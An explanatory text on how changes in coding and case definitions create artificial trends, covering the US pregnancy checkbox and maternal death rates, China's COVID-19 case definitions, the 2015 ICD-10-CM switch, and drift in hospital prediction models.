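In *Evaluation of the pregnancy status checkbox on the identification of maternal deaths*, Hoyert, Uddin and Miniño (2020) used dual coding, recoding deaths from 2015 and 2016 that had a maternal code without looking at the checkbox. They counted 1,527 maternal deaths with the checkbox and 498 without it, a comparability ratio of 3.07. The ratio was 2.15 for women under 25 and 14.14 for those aged 40 to 54. Without the checkbox, the national rate would have been 8.7 in both years, almost the same as the 2002 rate of 8.9.

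This exercise has a weakness that the recoding of the 1996 deaths did not. The doctors who filled in the 1996 certificates knew nothing of ICD-10, but those who filled in the later ones had the checkbox in front of them. A doctor who has ticked the box may see no need to mention the pregnancy again among the causes of death. If so, ignoring the box leaves less information than the old form would have contained, and the recoded figure is too low. Rossen and colleagues, who suggest this explanation, used a different method to estimate that the rates without a checkbox would have been 11.7 in 2015 and 12.2 in 2016.

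Joseph and colleagues (2024) compared maternal death rates in 1999–2002 and 2018–2021. TechTarget reports that the rate rose from 9.65 to 23.6 deaths per 100,000 live births by the official method. Their alternative method counts a death only if the certificate mentions pregnancy among the stated causes, and by that count the rate went from 10.2 to 10.4. They concluded that the high and rising official rates come from changes in how the country tracks maternal deaths.

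They left out the years in between because, as the American Action Forum explains, a ticked box from 2003 to 2017 replaced all the cause-of-death codes on a record with codes from the pregnancy chapter. A search of the coded data for mentions of pregnancy would therefore have returned every ticked record, and the original codes needed to correct for the rule had been overwritten. From 2018, a tick changed only the underlying cause.

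The total stayed flat, but its components changed. According to epocrates, deaths from direct obstetric causes, such as complications of childbirth, fell from 7.05 to 5.82 under the alternative method. Indirect deaths, from diseases that pregnancy made worse, must have risen by about as much. The second period also includes 2021, when the pandemic killed many pregnant women. Under the official method, indirect deaths rose from 1.24 to 9.41, and 87% of those in the second period counted as maternal because of a ticked box.

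### What staggered adoption makes possible

States added the pregnancy checkbox to their death certificates over 14 years, so the artifact raised the national maternal death rate gradually, which looked more like a real trend than a sudden jump would have. The staggered adoption also let researchers measure the artifact, because in any given year some states had the box and others did not. If every state had changed its certificate on the same day, analysts would have had trouble telling how much of the jump was real.

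The method is called difference-in-differences:

artifact = (change in states that adopt the box) − (change over the same years in states that have not yet adopted it).

In another invented example, suppose the rate rises from 10 to 19 in states that adopt the box and from 10 to 12 in states that do not. The second group still uses the old form, so its rise of 2 estimates the real trend. The other 7 points of the first group's rise are the artifact.

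In *Trends in Maternal, Fetal, and Infant Mortality in the US, 2000-2023*, Park, Bilinski and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for women aged 15 to 44 and found that the box added 6.78 deaths per 100,000 live births, or 66% of the rise between 2000 and 2019. The remaining rise was 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 8.8. The interval for the 66% is also wide, from 14% to 117%, so this study alone cannot rule out that most of the rise was real. However, when the team left out the codes for unspecified causes, which earlier research had linked to the checkbox, the estimated effect was only 1.82 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, as it should be if the box adds deaths mainly under those codes.

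Rossen and colleagues used the same adoption dates in another way. They lined up the states by the number of years before or after each one's change and measured the jump at that point. Their estimate is 9.6 deaths per 100,000 births, with an interval from 8.6 to 10.6. It is probably higher than the later estimate in part because it includes women over 44. They then modelled what the national rate would have been if no state had ever had the box, and if every state had had it from the start:

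| Year | Observed rate | No state has the box | Every state has the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 21.2 |
| 2005 | 15.1 | 9.6 | 19.0 |
| 2011 | 19.3 | 10.4 | 19.6 |
| 2017 | 21.6 | 12.8 | 23.5 |

The observed rate starts near the first modelled series and ends near the second. Neither series changed significantly over the period once the team had adjusted for age, race and state.

Both studies assume that the states adopting the box would have followed the trend without it, and that nothing else changed at the same time. The second assumption is doubtful, because some states may have introduced electronic registration or extra quality checks along with the new certificate. Rossen and colleagues tested it on deaths from accidents, suicide, homicide, overdoses and unknown causes. Among women aged 15 to 44, the share of deaths from these causes fell by 0.53 percentage points when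 the certificate changed, which suggests that the box had moved a few of them into the maternal category. Among girls under 10 and women aged 55 to 59, for whom coders ignore the box, the share should have stayed the same, but it rose by 0.21 points, mostly because of overdoses. Something other than the box therefore also affected the share.

The size of the artifact varied greatly by state. In Maryland the maternal death rate fell after the change, possibly because the state had already been asking about pregnancy and linking death records to other data. California asks about pregnancy in the past 12 months, so a death with a ticked box and no other evidence goes into a separate category for late maternal deaths. A national correction factor would be wrong for both states. It would also be wrong for racial groups, because the box added about 20 deaths per 100,000 births among Black women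 and 9 among white women, which widened the reported gap between them.

A correction should remove the false trend and keep real changes, and the pandemic tested this. In the series that leaves out unspecified causes, the rate stayed between 6.75 and 10.24 from 2000 to 2020, jumped to 18.86 in 2021 and returned to 10.23 in 2022. Park and colleagues contrast their flat pre-pandemic trend with the results of Fleszar and colleagues' 2023 Bayesian model, which has no term for the checkbox. That model pools information across states, groups and years, which reduces random noise but does not remove an error that spreads from state to state in the same direction.

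Since 2017 there have been no states without the box, so nobody can repeat the comparison for later changes to the national rules.

### Missed deaths and false ones

Staggered adoption shows how many deaths the box added to the count, but not how many of them were really maternal. The CDC, which includes NCHS, told NPR that the alternative method of Joseph and colleagues is "known to produce a substantial undercount". It gave ProPublica the example of a pregnant woman who dies of hypertension. If the doctor writes only "hypertension", the alternative method misses a death that the box catches. According to *CDC responds to maternal death rate study, refutes claims* in Becker's Hospital Review, the CDC also objected that the study does not show how large any overcount is.

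If a method misses the same share of deaths every year, its rate is too low but the trend is still right. The more serious problem for Joseph and colleagues is that doctors may mention pregnancy less often now that there is a box for it. Their method would then miss a growing share of deaths, and the rate it produces could stay flat while the true rate rose.

Rossen and colleagues give a formula for correcting the level:

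true deaths = counted deaths × p / s,

where p is the share of counted deaths that are truly maternal and s, as before, is the share of true maternal deaths that the certificates identify. A study of four states put p at 0.68 and s at 0.62. With those values the true number would be about 10% higher than the count, because the certificates missed slightly more deaths than they wrongly added.

The formula can also reconcile the old rule with the new one. Suppose certificates without the checkbox identify 60% of maternal deaths and 10% of the deaths they count are not maternal, while certificates with the checkbox identify 80% and 35% of the deaths they count are not maternal. The modelled 2017 rates of 12.8 without the checkbox and 23.5 with it then become 19.2 and 19.1. These shares are assumptions within the range of published estimates, and other choices give very different answers. The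 evidence that the checkbox caused much of the reported rise is therefore fairly strong, but the true rate could be well above the old form's rate of about 10.

NCHS has since changed the rules again. Since 2018, coders have disregarded the pregnancy checkbox for women aged 45 and over unless the stated causes of death also mention pregnancy. In 2023 the agency began asking states to verify checked boxes that indicated pregnancy at the time of death, and in 2024 it extended the checks to pregnancies in the year before death. NCHS's *Maternal Mortality Data* reports that about 26% of the records that states could verify in 2024 had checkbox errors. Many were for women aged 45 and over, whose records the 2018 rule would have corrected anyway, but a substantial number were for younger women. The checks also cover late maternal deaths, so subtracting 26% from the official rate would not correct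 it.

That rate fell from 18.6 in 2023 to 17.9 in 2024, when there were 649 deaths, according to *NCHS Releases Final 2024 Maternal Mortality Data* (Tsai, 2026). The difference is not statistically significant, and part of it could come from the wider checks. NCHS treats the introduction of the box as a break in the series and advises against comparing rates from before and after it, or inferring trends from the transition years.

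### Seven definitions of a COVID-19 case

China's National Health Commission issued its first national guideline for diagnosing COVID-19 on 15 January 2020 and its seventh on 3 March. Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, set out the differences:

| Version | In force from | Main change to who counts as a case |
|---|---|---|
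| 1 | 15 January | Link to Wuhan, four clinical signs including failed antibiotics, and full genome sequencing |
| 2 | 18 January | Antibiotics need not have failed; a PCR test is enough |
| 3 | 22 January | None (only the grading of severity changed) |
| 4 | 27 January | Links to other affected areas count; two clinical signs out of three are enough |
| 5 | 4 February | In Hubei, doctors may diagnose from symptoms and a chest scan without a virus test |
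| 6 | 18 February | Diagnosis without a virus test ends |
| 7 | 3 March | A blood test for antibodies can also confirm a case |

The early versions of the case definition suited an investigation into where the virus came from, so they required a link to Wuhan and signs of serious illness. As doctors learned more about the disease, the commission widened the definition to include milder cases and other places. Reported cases would therefore have risen even if infections had not.

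Tsang and colleagues modelled the daily number of people who fell ill and later became confirmed cases. In simplified form, before any control measures, the expected number on day t is

c(t) = A · e^(rt) · d(t),

where A is a constant that sets the starting level, r is the daily growth rate of the epidemic and d(t) is the share of infections that the definition in force detects, relative to the first version. On a logarithmic scale,

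log c(t) = log A + rt + log d(t).

Real growth is then a straight line with slope r, and each new definition moves the line up by a fixed amount.

The full model allows the growth rate to change on 23 January, when Wuhan went into lockdown, with a delay for the time between infection and symptoms. It also makes the steps gradual, because the average patient entered the statistics 8.6 days after falling ill. Someone who fell ill on 20 January might see a doctor after the 27th and be counted under version 4. The model therefore allows each version change to affect people who fell ill up to 10 days before it.

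The share of infections that became confirmed cases rose by a factor of 7.1 from version 1 to version 2, by 2.8 from version 2 to version 4, and by 4.2 from version 4 to version 5. Together, these increases imply that the fifth version detected more than 80 times as many infections as the first. If the fifth version had applied from the start, with enough tests, China would have had about 232,000 confirmed cases by 20 February (95% credible interval 161,000 to 359,000), compared with the official count of 55,508. In Wuhan, 114 people with confirmed infections had fallen ill by 1 January, while the fifth version would have counted an estimated 11,000.

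Anyone who fitted a single growth curve to the reported cases would have mistaken the steps for growth. At the adjusted Wuhan rate of 0.08 a day, an epidemic needs more than three weeks to grow by a factor of 7.1, which the change from version 1 to version 2 did on its own. The doubling time is log 2 divided by r, so an r that is too high makes it too short:

| Before 23 January | Daily growth, adjusted | Daily growth, unadjusted | Doubling time, adjusted | Doubling time, unadjusted |
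|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 0.08 | 0.15 | 8.7 days | 4.5 days |
| Rest of Hubei | 0.10 | 0.18 | 7.0 days | 3.9 days |
| Rest of China | 0.10 | 0.19 | 7.0 days | 3.6 days |

Small differences in r become large ones in a forecast. Over 30 days, growth of 0.08 a day multiplies cases by 11, and growth of 0.15 multiplies them by 90. The bias also carries over to the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people whom one case infects at the start of an outbreak. If the time between one infection and the next follows a gamma distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, then

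R₀ = (1 + rσ²/m)^(m²/σ²).

With a mean of 7.5 days and a standard deviation of 3.4, the adjusted growth rates give an R₀ of 1.8 to 2.0, and the unadjusted ones give 2.8 to 3.5. After the lockdown, versions 4 and 5 raised the number of detected cases while infections were falling. An analyst who ignored these revisions would have underestimated how fast the epidemic was shrinking, which would have made the control measures look less effective.

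These estimates rest on stronger assumptions than those for the checkbox. No region still used the old definition and could serve as a comparison, so Tsang and colleagues could identify a step only by assuming that growth was otherwise smooth. Each step therefore includes the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time. Testing capacity is the obvious candidate, especially for the last factor of 4.2, because they fitted the model to laboratory-confirmed cases, and diagnosis without a virus test could not have added to those directly. Diagnosis without a test was also an option only in Hubei, which might have allowed a comparison with other provinces, but they assumed that each change had the same effect everywhere.

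Tsang and colleagues estimate that 92% of cases before 23 January went undetected. A separate study by Li and colleagues, using a different model, supports the general size of that undercount, putting the share at around 85%. Neither figure would have helped an analyst at the time. The commission did not originally publish the first two versions, so in late January an outside modeller would have had to detect the largest of the three steps from the case counts alone.

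## The US switch of hospital and insurance codes in October 2015

US hospitals, doctors and health insurers record diagnoses in a national extension of the ICD, the Clinical Modification, which is more detailed than WHO's version partly because insurers base payments on it. They kept using the ninth version for 16 years after death statistics moved to the tenth. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) reports that the government planned to switch in 2013 but postponed the date twice. On 1 October 2015 the whole country changed from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM.

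Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, found the new codes on 99.8% of diagnoses in October 2015 insurance claims. The number of available codes rose from 14,567 to 71,486. Because everyone changed on the same day, no states were left on the old version for comparison, unlike with the pregnancy checkbox. Boyd, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Metrics and tools for consistent cohort discovery and financial analyses*, reported that consultants recommended coding records in both versions for a few months, but that very few organisations could afford it. Most analysts had to rely on the official translation tables and the monthly counts.

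### The official translation tables

The government published the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs), which translate between ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM in both directions. The forward file has an entry for every ICD-9-CM code and lists possible translations into ICD-10-CM. The backward file does the same for every ICD-10-CM code. The user's guide, the National Center for Health Statistics' *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), warns that "GEMs are not crosswalks", meaning that they do not give each code a single partner. They are still crosswalks in the broader sense of tables that link two code systems, but they do not show what proportion of a code's cases belongs under each possible translation.

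Each row pairs two codes and adds markers. One marker shows that the translation is only approximate, which is true of most rows. Another shows that a code has no counterpart in the other system, as with ICD-10-CM's codes for patients who took too little of a drug. A third shows that a translation needs several codes together. For example, "severe sepsis with septic shock" is one code in ICD-10-CM and two in ICD-9-CM.

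Where an old code has several successors, the user has to choose one. ICD-9-CM had one code for blood in the urine that is visible only under a microscope, and the forward file lists three possible translations. The old code does not contain the information needed to pick one, so the user needs the medical record or a rule of thumb.

Translating a code into the other system and back can produce a different code. HHS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, from the Department of Health and Human Services, contains the entries for an injury to the artery that supplies the kidney:

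- The backward file translates S35.411A, a laceration of the right renal artery, to 902.41, an injury to the renal artery.
- The forward file translates 902.41 to S35.403A, an unspecified injury of an unspecified renal artery.

The first step loses the side of the body and the type of wound because ICD-9-CM had no code for either. The second step follows from a rule that the forward file lists only the less specific code when both specific and less specific codes in the new system could fit. Boyd and colleagues report that, as a result, the forward file contains only 24% of the ICD-10-CM codes, and the backward file contains 70% of the ICD-9-CM codes.

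A researcher who needs to find the same kind of patient before and after the switch can miss patients by using only the forward file. That file maps 902.41 to S35.403A, and searching the new records for S35.403A misses every patient whose coder recorded the side. To find them, the researcher has to search the backward file for all the new codes that lead to 902.41. In the 2014 files, the old code for a benign breast tumour led forward only to the code for the right breast, so a search based on it would have missed all the tumours on the left.

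Some chapters were especially hard to translate code by code because ICD-10-CM organises them around a different fact. ICD-9-CM divided complications of pregnancy by whether the woman gave birth during that episode of care, while ICD-10-CM divides them by trimester, and neither can be worked out from the other. HHS notes that the GEMs could justifiably have linked every old code for placenta previa (a placenta that lies too low) to every new one. To limit the number of links, the GEMs instead follow fixed rules, such as pairing "unspecified episode of care" with "unspecified trimester", although they mean different things.

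Codes with the same name can also cover different diseases. Both versions have a code called "other specified bacterial diseases", but only the new version's code includes rhinoscleroma, an infection of the nose.

### How many codes have an exact partner

Boyd and colleagues sorted all the ICD-10-CM codes by the pattern of their links to ICD-9-CM. They found that 4,127 codes, about 6%, had a simple match in both directions. Another 57,013, or 82%, were "convoluted", their term for codes whose forward and backward links differ and often overlap with those of other codes.

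Ellis and colleagues write that only 5% of ICD-9-CM codes map one-to-one to ICD-10-CM codes. The 5% probably refers to ICD-10-CM codes instead, because 4,127 exact pairs would cover about 28% of ICD-9-CM codes. Either way, most codes have no exact match in the other system.

An earlier study by Boyd's team started from the old codes instead. It used diagnoses that doctors billed in 2010 to Illinois Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Kusnoor and colleagues report that 36% of the mappings were convoluted. According to Becker's ASC, the share ranged from 5% in haematology to 60% in obstetrics and injuries, and convoluted diagnoses accounted for 27% of emergency department costs.

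The 36% is the better measure of the disruption because it describes codes that doctors were using. The 82% is so high partly because each new code for a particular side, bone or visit counts separately. The new injury chapter alone has 39,869 codes, which map to only 1,995 old ones. Convoluted links are also harmless for some purposes. For example, the code for a lacerated right renal artery is convoluted, but it still maps to the right place for counting injuries in the old categories.

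### What groupers do

Most people who analyse the 71,486 codes use a grouper, software that collects them into a few hundred categories or fewer for payment, monitoring or prediction. When the codes change, the grouper's owner has to decide which category each new code belongs to. A category can keep its name and purpose but cover different patients after the change, so grouping is a second way a revision can create a false trend.

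Ellis and colleagues compared three groupers. The broadest was WHO's set of chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system, and they kept the number of chapters at 19 throughout. The second was a set of 127 categories that HHS uses to move money from health plans with healthier members to plans with sicker ones in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces. The third, from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), has 282 categories and is common in research and quality assessment.

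AHRQ made its first conversion before October 2015, using the GEMs to link each new code to one of its existing categories. Doctors and hospitals had not yet used the new codes in ordinary practice, so the owners of the groupers had no data to check whether a category would continue smoothly.

### Measuring a level change and a trend change

The data were insurance claims from January 2010 to December 2017 for people under 65 with private insurance, on average 22.1 million people a month. For each category and month, Ellis and colleagues counted the people with at least one diagnosis in it per 10,000 enrolled and adjusted for the length of the month. They then fitted an interrupted time series regression, which estimates how a series changed at a known date. In symbols,

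y_t = a + b·t + c·D_t + d·D_t·(t − t₀) + s_t + error,

where y_t is the rate in month t, t₀ is October 2015, and D_t is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The coefficient b is the trend before the switch and s_t the usual seasonal effect for that calendar month. The level change, c, is the sudden jump at the switch. The trend change, d, is the amount by which the monthly growth differs afterwards. By December 2017, 26 months after the switch, the rate differs from the continued old trend by

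c + 26d.

Comparing only the averages before and after the switch would have given wrong answers. Suppose a disease becomes more common by 3% of its starting rate every year, with no jump at the switch. The midpoint of the 69 months before the switch is four years earlier than the midpoint of the 27 months after it, so the two averages would differ by 12% of the starting rate. In the regression, the trend term b accounts for that difference, and the estimated jump is zero.

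The team called a change large if it was at least 20% of the category's rate in September 2015. Because they tested hundreds of categories, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of categories in the grouper.

| Grouper | Categories | Large level change | Large trend change | At least 20% off the old trend by December 2017 | Significant departure from a straight line |
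|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO chapters | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| HHS payment categories | 127 | 20 | 12 | 30 | 74 |
| AHRQ research categories | 282 | 46 | 27 | 61 | 165 |

No broad chapter changed by 20% or more at the switch, which suggests that people were about as ill as before and that doctors recorded about as many diagnoses. But many patients moved between categories within the same chapter, which chapter totals do not show. About 16% of the categories in each of the two finer groupers jumped by at least 20%. In the payment grouper, 12 categories differed from their old trend by at least 50% by the end of 2017.

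Like the study of China's case definitions, the method cannot separate the effect of the new codes from that of anything else that happened in October 2015, but the age, sex, location and plan types of the insured population barely changed that month. The assumption that rates follow straight lines is more worrying. As Ellis and colleagues acknowledge, if a rate had been levelling off gradually, two straight lines could show a break where there was none. This could explain some of the small departures in the last column of the table, but not a rate that doubled within a month.

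### Heart attacks, diabetes and births

For three groups of conditions, the team looked at the individual codes on either side of the switch to find out what had caused the jumps. These are some of the results for the payment categories:

| Payment category | People per 10,000, September 2015 | Level change | Further change by December 2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.88 | +131.5% | +15.9% | +147.4% |
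| Unstable angina and other acute heart disease | 2.85 | −31.6% | −7.5% | −39.1% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 27.52 | +92.4% | +23.7% | +116.1% |
| Diabetes without complications | 116.77 | −19.1% | −7.6% | −26.7% |
| Completed pregnancy with complications | 5.17 | −54.5% | +3.7% | −50.8% |

Doctors divide heart attacks into two types by the trace on an electrocardiogram. The HHS grouper left one type, non-STEMI, out of its heart attack category until its 2015 mappings. AHRQ's grouper already counted both types and showed no meaningful change. Most of the extra patients in the HHS category seem to have come from the neighbouring category for unstable angina, which lost about 0.9 people per 10,000 while the heart attack category gained about 1.2.

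The diabetes artifact began with a change in how diabetes with low blood sugar is coded. Under ICD-9-CM, a doctor could record diabetes and low blood sugar as two separate diagnoses, and the HHS grouper would not necessarily treat the diabetes as having a complication. ICD-10-CM has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, and the grouper puts it among the complications. At the switch, the category for diabetes with chronic complications gained about 25 people per 10,000, and the category without complications lost about 22. A model that uses the first category as an input would have applied that category's weight to nearly twice as many people.

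High blood sugar had a similar effect, and the GEMs show how a choice of translation can produce it. The backward file links the new code for type 1 diabetes with high blood sugar to an old code for diabetes "with other specified manifestations". HHS explains that the file leaves out a second candidate, an old code for uncontrolled diabetes without complications, because the first is a closer match. A grouper that follows this link moves any patient who would once have had the second code into a more serious category. AHRQ's categories for diabetes with and without complications showed no large change, so the new codes did not make the jump inevitable.

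The changes to pregnancy codes affected both the HHS and AHRQ groupers. HHS's category for completed pregnancies with complications fell by more than half, partly because HHS removed breech births and previous caesareans from it. AHRQ added many of the new, more specific codes to its existing categories. Its category for other complications of pregnancy rose by 66.6%, while the one for other complications of birth fell by 58.8%.

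Ellis and colleagues did not measure the effect on payments. In the marketplaces, the formula divides a given amount of money among the plans in a region, so a jump that affects all plans equally would largely cancel out. They expect a larger effect in Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, where such categories help determine the total amount. Their data come from plans that rarely receive extra money for sicker patients and so have little reason to record more serious diagnoses. Plans with a stronger incentive to do so may have shown different jumps.

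### Coders who did not follow the mappings

The jumps that Ellis and colleagues found could come from the grouper or from the people assigning the codes. In *An AI Method for Assessing Coding Consistency in a Large Dataset*, Nelson, Yin and colleagues (2024) built categories from the GEMs instead of using an existing grouper. They used the records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 171 medical centres and more than 1,000 outpatient sites.

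The two GEM files were merged, the direction of the links was ignored, and all codes connected by any chain of links were put into one cluster. A patient whose coder follows the mapping stays in the same cluster after the switch, even if the code for the illness has ten possible successors. If a cluster's total still jumps, either coders are not following the mapping or the mapping is faulty.

To decide what counted as a jump, the team trained a separate deep learning model for each cluster on weekly visits from 2001 to September 2015. Each model predicted the next week's visits from the previous 12 weeks and from 860 other measures, including the total number of visits, the numbers of different laboratory tests and the drugs that pharmacies had dispensed. Tests and prescriptions do not depend on the version of the ICD, so they help to show whether the illness itself had become more common.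 The team then calculated

score = |actual visits − predicted visits| / standard deviation of the model's errors before the switch,

and treated a score above 4 as abnormal. In the first week after the switch, 323 of the 687 clusters they could test, or 47%, exceeded it. The median score averaged over the following year was 3.94, so the disturbance was not confined to the first week. When people reviewed 98 of the clusters by eye, the model's scores agreed well with their judgements (an area under the curve of 93.6%, where 50% is chance).

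The 47% is not comparable with the 16% of Ellis and colleagues, who counted only changes of at least 20%. A score of 4 can reflect a small percentage change if the cluster was very predictable. The score also picks up some harmless changes because the team added up the frequencies of all the codes in a cluster. That total can fall when one new code replaces two old ones, even if every coder follows the mapping exactly. In the published version of the study, *Are ICD codes reliable for observational studies?* (2024), the team reviewed a random sample of clusters by hand. They judged the changes problematic in 66% and found no apparent explanation in 37%.

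The pattern also varied widely between sites. Nelson and colleagues compared each site with itself before the switch, so local differences in how common a disease was cannot explain the variation. All the sites belonged to one health system and had the same GEMs. As with the pregnancy checkbox, one national correction would not have fitted them all. Boyd and colleagues had expected something like this before the switch, because many clinics write their own short lists of codes for everyday use and a new coder or coding agency could noticeably change a hospital's counts.

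### A search box that changed a diagnosis

The software in which doctors enter diagnoses can have the same effect. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2019) followed eight groups of mental health diagnoses in ten health systems with more than 8 million members. Seven showed no sudden change. In the eighth, psychosis other than schizophrenia, the monthly rate fell from 48 to 33 people per 100,000. It fell at all ten systems, by about 30% at some and 60% at others.

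Most of the patients had a single old code for unspecified psychosis, 298.9, which has an obvious successor, F29, so this should have been one of the easier translations. But doctors in these systems often typed a word and picked from a list of suggested descriptions. At one site, 31 descriptions led to the old code, of which 11 contained "confusion" and five contained "dementia". Only 16 of the 31 led to F29 after the switch. Those with "confusion" or "dementia" led to other codes, such as disorientation, or to none. At the site with the smallest fall, 13 of the 14 descriptions that Stewart and colleagues list for the old code contained "psychosis".

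The new figures may be more accurate. The largest fall was among people aged 65 and over, and the researchers had earlier found that many first diagnoses of psychosis had no clear support in the medical notes, especially among older patients. Even so, a monitor would have shown a false drop of about a third in one month. An analyst also could not have estimated the size of the drop from another dataset. Kusnoor and colleagues cite a study of hospital patients in Medicare, the public programme for older Americans, in which psychoses rose by 10.9% at the switch.

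### The learning period and the military's missing injuries

Coders needed time to get used to ICD-10-CM. Kusnoor and colleagues cite an analysis of hospital records in which an inpatient stay took an average of 43.7 minutes to code in October 2015, 40.4 in February 2016 and 37.45 in July. The choice of codes took longer to settle. Ellis and colleagues found that doctors rarely used many of the new codes for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, before 2017. Growing use of new codes for diabetes caused by drugs or chemicals explains part of the continued rise in diabetes with complications. A correction factor estimated from the last months of 2015 would have been out of date two years later.

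Inscore, Gonzales and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of transitioning to ICD-10-CM on acute injury surveillance*, allowed for some of this by leaving out the first three months after the switch. They compared outpatient records of injuries among active-duty US military personnel in the year to August 2015 with those for 2016. Injury diagnoses fell 11%, from 661,027 to 588,284, while the number of personnel fell 1.6%. If diagnoses had fallen only in proportion to personnel, there would have been about 62,000 more in 2016.

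Injuries to the spine and back fell from 6.8% of the total to 2.3%, a drop of roughly 31,000 diagnoses that made up more than 40% of the whole decline. Inscore and colleagues think many of these patients moved to the chapter on diseases of the muscles and skeleton. Under ICD-9-CM, doctors seem to have often recorded an old injury as new when a patient came back with lasting pain. ICD-10-CM has more codes for such conditions, and its injury codes show whether a visit is the first for that injury.

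The breakdown of leg injuries changed even more. Unspecified leg injuries fell from 12.1% of all injuries to 0.1%, while lower leg and ankle injuries rose from 13.0% to 19.9%. Leg injuries as a whole rose only from 43.0% to 43.7%. If the military had started a programme to prevent back injuries in the autumn of 2015, the figures for back injuries would have made it look very successful.

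## Hospital prediction models tested across the 2015 switch

After the switch in October 2015, a model that takes diagnosis codes as inputs received different codes for the same patient's condition. Several research teams have measured the effect on predictions using MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers 2008 to 2019, so it includes several years of data under each version of the codes. The hospital also switched to a far more detailed system of procedure codes. Grundmann, Papaioannou and colleagues (2024), in *Data Drift in Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes*, count 3,878 procedure codes in the old version and 71,920 in the new one.

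MIMIC-IV's main weakness for this purpose is that, to protect patients' privacy, it gives only a three-year date range for each patient, and the switch falls in the middle of the 2014–2016 range. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) uses the midpoint of the range as the year. Other researchers estimate a year that can be wrong by one in either direction. But each code is stored with its version, which shows which side of the switch an admission was on even without the date.

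### A map of twelve years

Fernández-Narro's team predicted death in hospital from age, sex, ethnic group, and the stay's diagnosis and procedure codes. Of the 239,246 admissions, 6,970 (2.9%) ended in death. Coders usually assign these codes after a patient leaves, so a doctor could not have used such a model during the stay, but it still shows how changing the codes affects predictions.

Grouping the codes of both versions into common chapters worked badly for procedures at first, because most of the old chapters matched a single new one, "Medical and Surgical". The team divided that chapter into 13 parts, which brought the total to 61 inputs. They trained separate models for each year and tested each on patients from all 12 years.

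They also made a map of how the years differ, which does not depend on any prediction model:

1. A statistical method reduces the 61 inputs for each admission to three coordinates, so that similar admissions lie close together.
2. For each year, the team estimates how densely the admissions fill each part of this three-dimensional space.
3. They compare the densities for every pair of years, which gives 66 numbers, one for the difference between each pair.
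4. A technique called multidimensional scaling draws each year as a point and places the points so that the distances between them match the 66 numbers as closely as possible.
5. A clustering algorithm divides the points into groups.

On such a map, a slow trend looks like a chain of points and a sudden change looks like a gap. The main map uses only the inputs, so it shows covariate shift. To look for concept shift, the team estimated separate densities for patients who died and patients who survived. The three coordinates keep only 15% of the variation in the data, but reducing the inputs with another method gave the same overall pattern.

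The map of the inputs had two clusters, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, despite the shared chapters. The chapters for circulatory and endocrine diseases became less common, while the one for symptoms and signs became more common. The share of patients who died stayed about the same.

To compare this map with the models' performance, the team made a second map from the test results. For recall, the share of deaths that a model correctly predicts, the random forest models fell into the clusters 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. The two maps differ only in where they place 2014. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that they would match at least this closely by chance. Of the 924 ways to choose six years out of 12, 14 would do so (counting matches with the labels reversed), so the probability is 14/924, or about 0.015. The published figure is 0.02. The probability was also below 0.05 for nearly all the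 other measures.

This test is weaker than it looks because it assumes the years could fall into clusters in any order. If the inputs and the performance both changed steadily for unrelated reasons, each would probably split into an early half and a late half, and the association could still be significant. A significant result shows that the two changed at about the same time but does not identify the cause. Fernández-Narro's team acknowledges that the estimated dates may also have made the break look sharper than it was, although the main conclusions held when the team used the original three-year ranges.

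Models generally did best when their training and test years were both before the switch or both after it. The team shows the performance drops as coloured grids without giving an average, and the p-values do not measure the size of the drops. The study is therefore better evidence that the switch affected performance than of how large the effect was.

### A sepsis model that fell almost to chance

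*AI Gone Astray*, an earlier investigation by Yang, Karstens and colleagues at MIT and the news site STAT, does give figures for the same hospital. The researchers built models to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, six hours before it began. They could not get the commercial models that hospitals use, so they imitated two from their published lists of inputs. The list from Epic, a maker of hospital records software, includes vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and chronic illnesses. The list from the company Dascena has only age and six vital signs.

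The team trained the models on patients from 2008–2010 and measured their AUC in each later period. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic inputs, neural network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
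| Same, without ICD codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Epic inputs, logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Same, without ICD codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Dascena inputs, neural network | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

With the Epic inputs, the neural network lost 0.204 over the decade. When the team removed the nine illnesses that depended on ICD codes and retrained it, it lost only 0.045. Yang and colleagues concluded that the switch was a major cause of the decline. But the logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without those illnesses, so the effect of the switch depended on the type of model.

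Before the switch, the codes improved the neural network's score only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.729 in 2008–2010, so losing the information in them should have lowered the score by about 0.01. After the switch, the codes added about 0.16 to the drop in its score, which suggests that the new codes made its predictions worse than having no codes would have.

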